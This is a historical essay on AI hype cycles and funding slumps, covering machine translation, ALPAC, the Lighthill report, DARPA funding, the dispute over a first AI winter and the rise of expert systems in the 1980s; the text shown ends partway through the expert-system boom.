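# AI hype cycles, the AI winter of the 1980s, and how expectations of artificial general intelligence shape policy attention

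## What an AI winter is, and when the booms and slumps came

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research and interest in it fall sharply after a boom. In a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan's government would give up its AI computer project, every startup would go under, and nobody would get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely, but by the end of 1992 the Pentagon had dropped its vehicle, Japan's project had closed with many of its goals unmet, and the makers of special computers for AI programs had lost their market.

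Some researchers were already calling what McDermott described an "AI winter". They took the name from "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Historians agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s but disagree about whether there was an earlier one in the 1970s.

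Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time, even if they later come true. Many writers also describe a hype cycle, a supposed sequence of rising expectations, disappointment and partial recovery, which the consulting firm Gartner draws as a chart.

The largest claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. Surveys of AI experts often use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI capability will arrive. Policy attention is the time, staff, money and law-making that governments give to a subject, and its usual measures are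 hearings, bills and budgets.

The expectation is older than these names. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years (quoted by Haigh in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Communications of the ACM). Forecasts like Simon's, and the money that came and went with them, raise three questions: what caused the collapses, how expectations of AGI affect governments, and how much anyone can infer about current timelines from the earlier booms and failed forecasts.

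### Two ways of building AI

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the late 1950s to the 1980s, consists of programs that manipulate symbols using rules written by people. The symbols stand for objects or facts, the rules specify what follows from them, and the program searches through possible sequences of steps until it reaches its goal. In SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis, the symbols stood for blocks on an imaginary table, and the program could answer typed questions about which block was bigger or move blocks on request. The table had to be simple because in a richer world the number of possible sequences grows so fast that the computer runs out of time and memory before it finds an answer. Partly for this reason, researchers in the 1970s shifted their effort from general reasoning to knowledge of particular subjects. This led to the expert system, a program that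 applies rules from human specialists to a narrow problem. Its builders interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it.

A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by people. It consists of adjustable numbers, called weights, that link inputs to outputs. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an early one, the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s to recognise images. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 weights, which drove eight outputs, and during training the machine adjusted the weights so that the outputs fitted the sample data better. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove that limit but make it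 harder to tell which weights caused an error. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in *Nature* in 1986, works backwards from the error to find how much to change each weight. It needs a lot of data and computing power, and neural networks stayed marginal until 2012, when AlexNet, a system by Hinton and two of his students, easily won an image-recognition contest. The large language models of the present boom are also neural networks.

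### Who paid

The Dartmouth workshop of 1956, usually considered the start of AI as a field, ran on a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Larger-scale research depended on US military funding. The Air Force and the Navy paid for much of the early work, and from the 1960s through the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, first called ARPA and later DARPA, provided most of the American support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). One ARPA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Researchers in Britain depended on the Science Research Council, a public body.

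From 1982 to 1992, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project, which tried to build computers for logical reasoning. Reporters at the time described it as a multibillion-dollar effort on the scale of the moon landing (Los Angeles Times, *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut*, 1989), but it received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

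Companies began investing in AI on a large scale only in the 1980s, and they soon outspent governments. They built or bought expert systems and Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations for running programs in Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time. The AI researcher Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives about $1 billion as the usual estimate of commercial investment in 1985. That figure is rough, but it is more than six times the $157 million that the US government spent on AI research that year. For 2024, Senator cites an estimate of more than $252 billion in corporate investment worldwide.

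Before companies entered the field, AI research depended on a few officials. Haigh gives three reasons in Communications of the ACM: a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, the work needed large and expensive computers, and for decades it produced nothing with clear commercial potential to attract other sponsors. Researchers had to persuade a few rich backers that a spectacular success was close, and when one of them lost faith, there was often nobody else to ask for money.

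### Booms and slumps from 1954 to 2026

Most of the dates and sums in the chronology below come from the National Research Council, Senator, and Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. Several of the booms overlap because funders backed different branches of AI at the same time.

| Years and subject | Promise | Who paid | What went wrong | What funders or buyers cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1966: machine translation | Fast automatic translation of Russian documents | US military and intelligence agencies | ALPAC, a scientific panel, found machines slower, dearer and less accurate than human translators | US money for machine translation |
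| Late 1950s–1969: early neural networks | Machines that learn to recognise images and, in time, to translate | US Navy | Minsky and Papert showed the limits of single-layer networks | Most support for neural networks, until the mid-1980s |
| 1956–1973: symbolic AI. Slump of 1974–1980 (disputed) | Machines that can fill any human role in an organisation by 1985 | ARPA, US Air Force and Navy, British Science Research Council | Methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones; the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field harshly in 1973; Congress tied defence research to military needs | Much British support; in the US, robotics and research without a military purpose |
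| 1971–1976: speech understanding | A program that follows continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words | DARPA, $3 million a year | Researchers and officials disagreed over whether the systems had met the goal | A planned five-year continuation |
| 1980–1987: expert systems and Lisp machines. Slump from 1987 | Programs that match human specialists | Companies, about $1 billion in 1985 | Systems failed outside their narrow subjects and cost too much to maintain; ordinary workstations overtook Lisp machines | Company AI groups, orders, startup investment |
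| 1982–1992: Fifth Generation | Computers that think, talk and obey spoken commands | Japan's trade ministry, about ¥54 billion | The project missed many goals, and Japanese computer makers did not want its technology | The ministry ended the project after its planned ten years |
| 1983–late 1980s: Strategic Computing | A self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for pilots, a battle manager for the Navy | DARPA, $1 billion planned over ten years | Contractors had trouble meeting the milestones | The vehicle, at the end of 1987; DARPA turned to high-performance computing |
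| 2012–2026: deep learning and language models | Software that does skilled work and, for some of its backers, leads to AGI | Mostly companies, more than $252 billion in 2024 | No general collapse by October 2026 | No general cut by October 2026 |

Some of these cuts affected only one branch of AI. ALPAC ended American support for machine translation in 1966, in the middle of what most accounts call the golden age of AI. Japan's ministry let a ten-year project run its full term rather than cancelling it, and the *New York Times* report that San José State University reprints shows that the disappointment was with the results of the $400 million project. The late 1980s were different because the expert-system companies, the Lisp machine makers and DARPA's largest AI programme all got into trouble within a few years of one another.

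### Four things that can fall separately

People who warn of a new AI winter may be referring to any of four things: research spending by governments, foundations and companies; sales of AI products; public interest, which includes press coverage, book mentions, conference attendance and students' choices; or technical progress, meaning improvement in what the best systems can do. The definition of an AI winter covers research spending and public interest but not sales or technical progress. In the past, all four have moved at different times and sometimes in opposite directions.

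When AI sales fell quickly in the 1980s, American research funding was still growing. Teknowledge, a Californian company that sold tools for building expert systems, reported that its sales fell by 31 per cent in one quarter, and it shed 60 of its 200 employees, according to Tech Monitor. Federal spending on AI research, including the Strategic Computing programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988, by the National Research Council's figures. Without that programme, spending fell from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988. The clearer decline came later and is harder to measure. The DARPA budget line that included its basic AI research shrank from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, but that line also funded work on microelectronics and other subjects, and DARPA funded applied AI separately.

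Interest in AI can also move differently from funding. The dispute over the 1970s centres on this difference, because leading laboratories complained of tighter funding while membership of the main American society for AI specialists nearly tripled in five years, from 1,241 to 3,500. In the next slump, interest probably took far longer to recover than most participants expected. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Mentions of artificial intelligence in a large collection of English texts were still falling in 2010, when they were at less than a third of their peak.

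Technical progress did not stop in those years. IBM's researchers applied statistical methods to speech and then, in the late 1980s, to translation, with much better results than hand-written rules had given. By about 1992 such methods were normal in language processing, and in 1996 a neural network from Bell Labs went into commercial machines that read bank cheques. US patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though the National Research Council warns that the patent office had also changed its rules on algorithms. The label AI had become a liability, and much of this work went on under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so counting uses of the label exaggerates how far the research declined.

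Progress is the quantity that matters most for forecasting timelines, and the evidence that it falls along with the others is weak. An investor would learn a great deal from a crash in sales or share prices, but someone forecasting AGI would learn less. A crash could still slow research after a delay if the companies that lost customers were also funding the research, and research depends on such companies much more now than it did in 1985.

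Different measures also help explain why writers disagree about when the last winter ended. Senator looks at trends in research and puts the end in the mid-1990s, when statistical learning was on the rise. Haigh looks at public discussion, conference attendance and the major computer science prizes, and says the winter lasted two decades. Both mostly describe the United States and Britain. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

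## How early promises won research money and how reviews withdrew it, 1954 to 1976

Between 1954 and 1976, several branches of AI research went through the same sequence. Researchers demonstrated a program that worked on a small scale, somebody predicted how soon it would work on a large one, and a public agency paid for the attempt. Some years later, reviewers compared the results with the prediction, and the agency cut its support. Machine translation was the first branch to complete this sequence.

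### Machine translation, from 49 sentences to ALPAC

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed each one in English within seconds. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules for matters such as word order and choosing between two English meanings of a Russian word. Its makers had picked 49 sentences that these words and rules could handle. A sentence from a Russian newspaper would almost certainly have contained something the program lacked, so the demonstration did not show how often the method would work on ordinary text.

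Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. American military and intelligence agencies wanted to follow Soviet science, and by the mid-1960s the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation.

In 1964 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA set up the ALPAC committee to assess the machine translation research they were funding. The committee, chaired by the Bell Laboratories engineer John Pierce, reported in 1966 that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016). Part of its evidence came from a group at Georgetown, which tried to produce usable translations in 1962 after eight years of work. People had to correct the output by hand, and the corrected version took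 slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation. The committee called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

ALPAC's members were right about the systems of 1966, but their test was narrow. They asked whether machines could soon beat human translators on price and quality, and they found no shortage of translators. They also recommended further support for basic research in computational linguistics, but American funding for machine translation largely ended anyway.

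### What Simon, Good and Minsky predicted

The founders of AI made much larger predictions in the same years. The table lists the main forecasts Muehlhauser found in the original texts, with the dates they imply. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and codebreaker.

| Forecaster and year | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion, and computer music that critics accept as having aesthetic value | 1967 |
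| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain", if anyone builds one within a century | 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines technically capable of any work that a man can do | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines that "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" (Minsky died in 2016) |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that can design better machines, for roughly $500 million | 1978 |
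| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | More probably than not by 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

Some of this confidence came from chess. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, and the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1983 that the first AI researchers thought a program that captured the essence of great chess would also capture the core of human thought. Simon's chess forecast took 40 years to come true instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the program could only play chess.

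Good gave ranges for when his machine would arrive, and he revised them. He put it about 20 years away in 1959, 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. In those 11 years his predicted date moved about 15 years later, from about 1979 to about 1994, although by 1970 he was also describing a more capable machine.

Simon's 1960 forecast, one of the most quoted in the history of AI, is weaker in context than it sounds. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but he was discussing which jobs people would hold in 1980. He reasoned from comparative advantage, the economic principle that firms give machines the tasks where their edge over people is greatest and leave people the rest, even tasks a machine could do. Simon expected people to keep work such as operating earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and solving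 some kinds of unfamiliar problem. His forecast therefore fell short of HLMI, which by definition does every task more cheaply than a person. It was still wrong by a wide margin, because machines did not have the technical ability to do all human work by 1980.

The most extreme forecast of the period may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Darrach also described the robot hurrying from office to office. Bert Raphael, who worked at SRI, told McCorduck that his group never demonstrated anything to Darrach because they were changing computers during his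 visit. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Darrach was an unreliable reporter, but Minsky's later account of his own views is not firm evidence either. Minsky said he had shared the estimate of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. Minsky's 1967 forecast is a safer example of the optimism of the time because he published it himself.

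### How ARPA chose what to fund

These forecasts made AI famous, but they do not fully explain why the Pentagon paid for it. J. C. R. Licklider, the official who did most to fund the field, was more cautious than its founders. He was a psychologist who became the first head of ARPA's computing office in 1962. In 1960 he had written about a coming partnership between people and computers, citing an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. He estimated that the partnership would take five years to develop and would then be useful for 15, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

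Licklider told the Pentagon that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to receive information and give orders. That category was broad enough to cover theorem proving, language, graphics and hand-eye coordination, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a chapter of *Funding a Revolution*. For the first 10 to 15 years, the leading researchers could treat their work as having no immediate application. IBM, the obvious commercial sponsor, had helped start the field but lost interest after an internal report of about 1960 opposed broad support for AI.

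Another chapter, the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), describes how the computing office worked. A programme manager with an idea had to convince two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA. The office did not send proposals to outside scientists for review. It gave large, often multi-year contracts to whole groups at a few universities, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The managers were usually academics serving for two years, and a departing head could choose his successor. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA. He sent MIT a great deal of ARPA's money and later returned there to run the project it funded. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls this arrangement a little too cosy by modern standards.

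This way of funding computer research was very successful. The same office paid for time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, for early computer graphics, and for the network from which the Internet developed. Most of these projects had results that were easy to check, such as whether a network carried messages. AI's goal of "a machine that thinks" was easy to understand but hard to measure. While a sympathetic official was in charge, nobody needed to decide in advance what would count as success.

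SRI founded its AI centre in 1966 to develop "automatons" that could collect and transmit information in a hostile environment, much like a robot scout. The centre's robot, Shakey, "could barely negotiate straight corridors", in the words of the historian Daniel Crevier. But to make it move at all, the researchers had to devise new methods of planning and machine vision, and those methods lasted. This result would have satisfied an official who had paid for basic research, but not one who had paid for a scout.

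Exact figures for AI funding in this period are scarce. The whole computing office, of which AI was one part, had about $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. MIT's Project MAC, which included Minsky's AI group but was mainly about time-sharing, received $25 million from 1963 to 1970. The National Research Council gives yearly figures for AI alone only from 1984, when DARPA spent $21.6 million on basic and $56 million on applied AI research, rising to $36 million and $151 million by 1988. These figures don't show how much DARPA's spending on AI rose or fell between 1970 and 1984, which includes all of the supposed first winter.

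### What the Mansfield restrictions changed

In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of the computing office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. His office then had to justify that line to the Pentagon and Congress, and began asking researchers for interim reports and more tangible results.

In 1969 Congress restricted military research in general. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained that the Pentagon had spent $400 million in one year on research with no definite mission. Officials replied that this was the total for all their relatively basic research, and that much of it did bear on military needs, according to a report published by the American Institute of Physics. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which historians call the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Pentagon from spending money authorised by the act on any research project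 without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, to find out what the Pentagon had done about it. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, finished in June 1970, reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. The disqualified projects that drew on that year's money accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of the $379 million available. The Navy, for example, gave up a 14-year study of how to prevent tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors left the service too soon to benefit.

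ARPA disqualified no projects under the new rule. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had already turned the agency towards military needs in 1967 and 1968, so the rule mostly required them to put each project's relevance in writing. The auditors were not entirely convinced and questioned projects including one, worth nearly $9.6 million, to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which they thought might be the NSF's responsibility.

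The strict rule lasted for one budget. In October 1970, the U.S. Congress replaced it with a much looser test in section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970). A project now needed only to have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, "a potential relationship to a military function ...". In the next section, Congress called for more government support for basic science, with a larger share of it going through the NSF. The looser test became permanent, and in 1988 Congress wrote it into the U.S. Code (2011).

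Haigh dates the ban on ARPA research without a direct military purpose to 1973. This is probably a mistake, because the wording he describes matches the 1969 act, and the looser test was in force by 1973. He also dates ARPA's renaming as DARPA to 1973, but the National Research Council dates it to 1972.

Neither law directly stopped much AI research. But the auditors examined only the first few months, and the pressure continued after the strict wording was gone. Some programme managers expected that they would only have to rewrite their project descriptions, and they were often right. Still, basic research gradually moved from DARPA to the NSF, and after 1971 most of the growth in the computing office's budget went to applied work. When Licklider returned for a second term in 1974, the office had changed. George Heilmeier, who came from industry and directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wanted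 AI "to produce something that would be useful", one of his managers recalled.

Hans Moravec, a graduate student in Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, told Crevier that researchers' first promises to DARPA had been much too optimistic and that the results fell well short of them. He said the researchers felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more. He also recalled talk at DARPA of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

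A researcher who depends on one patron and promises less at renewal admits that the earlier promise was wrong, while a larger promise carries no risk as long as nobody checks it. But Moravec was one student recalling events years later, and the National Research Council found that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". His description of how proposals grew may be right even if his memory of the punishment is too dramatic or fits only a few contracts.

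### Lighthill's review and the British cut

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge with no expertise in AI, to survey the field, and it published his report in 1973 together with several replies. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Council's aim was to justify withdrawing its funding from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. In *What Is Science For?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar found that the Council steered the apparently independent report at the start, but he gives Lighthill a larger part in the outcome. He traces the report's argument to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems.

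Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, including industrial and military uses. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. The B in category B stood both for building robots and for the bridge that this work was supposed to form between A and C. Lighthill supported A and C because each served a purpose outside AI, A in industry and C in biology and psychology. He judged B by what it had contributed to A and C, found very little, and opposed funding ambitious work that tried to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence.

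Lighthill's technical explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the same growth in possible sequences that kept SHRDLU to its simple table. A program with ten possible actions at each step has 100 two-step plans to consider and ten billion ten-step plans. In his view, programs avoided the explosion when programmers put in detailed human knowledge of one subject, and they then succeeded because of that knowledge, not because of any general theory of intelligence.

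Computer scientists were finding support for the first part of this argument in the new theory of computational complexity. They showed that many central problems in planning, learning and reasoning are NP-complete or harder. For every known method that solves all cases of such a problem, the time needed grows explosively as the problem gets bigger. These results concern the worst cases, however, so programs may still do well on many of the cases people care about.

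McCarthy replied in a review published in 1974 that Lighthill's three categories left out the main subject. In his view, AI researchers study how problem solving works and what information it needs, regardless of the application or whether any animal solves problems the same way. If that is a science, it is a mistake to judge it only by its usefulness to automation and biology. Michie also defended machine intelligence as a subject in its own right, and debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973 with McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on his side. He valued robots as experiments because a machine that has to see, plan and handle objects exposes weaknesses that may not appear in separate programs.

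McCarthy accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that much AI work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes the result without explaining the mechanism behind it. ALPAC's complaint about selected text was similar. Agar, as Haigh summarises him, argues that researchers had long blurred the line between particular techniques and general intelligence, which let them make vast promises on the basis of narrow achievements. This also made them vulnerable, because an opponent who showed that the techniques were not linked to general intelligence could dismiss the achievements along with the promises.

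According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, Lighthill's report was the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI in all but two universities. Michie's robot programme did not survive. The report's effect in the United States is much less certain. The Pentagon set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI work, and its members, who included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. James Fleck, who studied the episode in 1982, concluded that DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

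### Speech understanding and perceptrons

DARPA did set a measurable goal for its speech understanding programme, but the outcome was still disputed. Roberts started the programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC and who, by Roberts's account, thought computers could not be made to understand speech. Roberts wanted a system that could follow 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Licklider and Allen Newell, Simon's closest collaborator, reduced this to 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room, on a restricted subject. Contrary to Moravec's pattern, the official had the extravagant hopes and the researchers persuaded him to aim lower.

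Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goal in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about one sentence in twenty, where the target allowed one in ten. But speakers could use only the sentence patterns its builders had stored in it, and nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. Some researchers and DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and DARPA ended it without the second five years Roberts had intended. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but lacked "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

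The judgement looks harsh in hindsight. DRAGON, HARPY's predecessor at Carnegie Mellon, had used statistics instead of rules of grammar. Its inventors later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 sold a successful dictation program for personal computers. When DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. Good methods then spread quickly, though critics thought the annual contests narrowed the range of ideas people tried.

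Research on perceptrons, the early neural networks, also won money with promises and then lost it, but without an official review. In 1958 Rosenblatt and the Navy presented the idea to the press, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In a 1969 book, Minsky and Papert proved, among other things, that a network with one layer of weights cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. According to a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, money for neural network research soon "dwindled to almost nothing". Minsky and Papert were also competitors of the perceptron researchers, since their MIT laboratory depended on ARPA's support for symbolic AI.

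### Whether the 1970s were an AI winter

Many accounts join these events into a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that this story comes more from online summaries than from historical research, and he cites two measures as evidence against it. The first is membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. Membership doubled between 1969 and 1973, then nearly tripled by mid-1978, in what should have been the worst years.

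The growth of computing as a whole does not account for the rise in SIGART membership. The ACM's total membership increased by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. These numbers are good evidence that interest in AI was spreading far beyond the few famous laboratories, but much weaker evidence about research funding. Membership could in principle triple while research budgets fell, because joining a society costs little, a member need not be doing research, and some of the newcomers may have been students whose training ARPA had funded in better years.

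Haigh's second measure is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of English books. Its use stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, the period most accounts call the golden age, but recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. The count measures how much people wrote about AI, not whether they approved of it, and several books of the period attacked the field.

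The evidence on funding is thinner and mixed. Combined military spending on mathematics and computer science reached its lowest level in two decades in 1975, according to the National Research Council, but AI was only a small part of that total. DARPA's budget for basic computing research also declined during the 1970s. However, the three main university laboratories kept most of their AI money. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at SRI in those years, wrote in his history of the field that promising applications sustained overall funding from government and industry, and called the period from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

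An AI winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, and the United States does not appear to have had one in the 1970s. Interest rose, and no source gives figures showing a sharp fall in total AI funding. American robotics researchers, and those used to funding without conditions, did have a bad decade. Haigh suggests that their experience came to represent the whole field because people from the best-known laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Britain fits the definition better because its main funder withdrew from most of the subject at once, although Haigh's figures do not measure British interest separately.

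Expectations of human-level machines fell almost everywhere. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed them as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and most researchers who answered a 1972 survey already expected to wait more than 20 years for them. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" when he visited as a new student in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, the demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations, and their methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

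## How expert systems and rivalry with Japan built the boom of the 1980s

The methods that disappointed Hillis at MIT were meant to work on any subject. Edward Feigenbaum, by then a professor at Stanford, instead built programs that were good at one subject but useless outside it. In the early 1980s companies began to pay for such programs. Governments soon spent heavily on AI again, more because they feared Japan than because of what the programs could do.

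### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

Feigenbaum's first expert system, DENDRAL, worked out a molecule's structure from its chemical formula and the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the system grew out of Feigenbaum's chance meeting with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was studying how a NASA spacecraft might recognise life on Mars. Feigenbaum's group asked Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi how they read such data, and turned their answers into rules. Feigenbaum drew from this work what he called the knowledge principle, that a program succeeds mainly because of the amount and quality of its expert knowledge, and less because of its method of reasoning.

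An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base contains facts and if-then rules. The inference engine is a general program that finds a rule whose conditions match the facts, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats this until no more rules apply. The person who collects the rules is the knowledge engineer. Suppose a knowledge engineer has interviewed a mechanic about cars that will not start, and has written down four rules:

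1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are bright, then the starter motor is broken.
3. If the battery is flat, then recharge it.
4. If the starter motor is broken, then replace it.

A driver reports that the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim. Rule 1 matches, so the inference engine adds "the battery is flat" to the facts. Now rule 3 matches too, and the program correctly advises the driver to recharge the battery. It can also print the two rules it used, so a mechanic can check the reasoning.

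A second driver has left the lever of an automatic car in "drive", a position in which most automatics will not start. The engine does not turn and the headlights are bright, so rules 2 and 4 lead the program to recommend replacing a working starter motor. A mechanic would have glanced at the lever, and so might not have thought to mention it in the interview. Nothing in the output distinguishes this answer from the correct one. The knowledge engineer can add a condition about the lever, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

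An inference engine can also work backwards, starting from a possible conclusion and asking the user only for the facts relevant to it. Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, worked this way. Its builders later took out the medical rules and kept the rest as Emycin, a "shell" that other people could fill with rules on other subjects. Companies could sell shells because the buyers supplied the knowledge.

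Writing an expert system's rules was a lot of work. Mycin's 475 rules took 20 person-years, or about 24 rules per person per year, although that includes the time its builders spent inventing the method. But Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional.

### XCON and its $40 million

XCON did the most to persuade companies. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not the Drew McDermott who warned of an AI winter) delivered it to Digital Equipment Corporation in 1980. Digital built its VAX computers to order from a long catalogue of processors, memory boards, cabinets and cables, and an order might omit a necessary part or combine incompatible ones. XCON turned the customer's requirements into a complete configuration for the factory. The first release had 480 rules, written in a language DARPA had helped fund. Haigh reports in Communications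 of the ACM that almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems explained how XCON had cut months from delivery times by eliminating a long review and testing process.

This task suited the method unusually well. Digital's own engineers had designed many of the parts and knew which ones worked together, and a wrong configuration showed up when someone tried to assemble the machine. Doctors and military commanders have neither advantage. But Digital kept introducing new parts, so the rules needed constant revision, and few people noticed the cost at first.

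The usual figure for XCON's savings is $40 million a year by the mid-1980s. Roland and Shiman attribute it to Digital's own estimate, and Haigh adds that Digital claimed it for XCON and a related system together. Other accounts give $25 million a year, or $40 million over six years. The six-year figure may be a garbled version of the annual one, since a widely used textbook gives $40 million a year for 1986, when XCON had been in service for six years. None of these figures comes from an independent audit, and Digital had a reason to advertise the success because it sold computers that other companies used to run expert-system software. XCON almost certainly saved Digital a great deal of money, but the exact amount is uncertain.

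### Start-ups, company AI groups and Lisp machines

Peter Hart's career moved with the funding. He worked on robotics at SRI until ARPA's funding for the robot ran out, then helped build PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding minerals. He ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 he co-founded an expert-system company called Syntelligence. He later recalled that new firms seemed to be forming at a rate of one a week. Press coverage also helped the boom. In September 1983 the CBS Evening News reported that PROSPECTOR, which contained the knowledge of nine geologists, had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State.

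Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. One, IntelliGenetics, started in 1980 by selling biologists access to a program that planned gene-cloning experiments. Sales were slow, so at Feigenbaum's suggestion the company developed a general-purpose shell from Emycin. It released the shell in late 1983, as it was running short of money, and then renamed itself IntelliCorp to sound more like a computer firm. Feigenbaum set up another company, Teknowledge, with 19 colleagues, mostly from Stanford. The founders were leading researchers with little business experience. Teknowledge began mainly as a consultancy and later sold a shell for personal computers at $12,000 a copy.

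Nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group, according to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and estimated that it saved $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. DuPont's typical system was therefore a modest office tool, unlike XCON.

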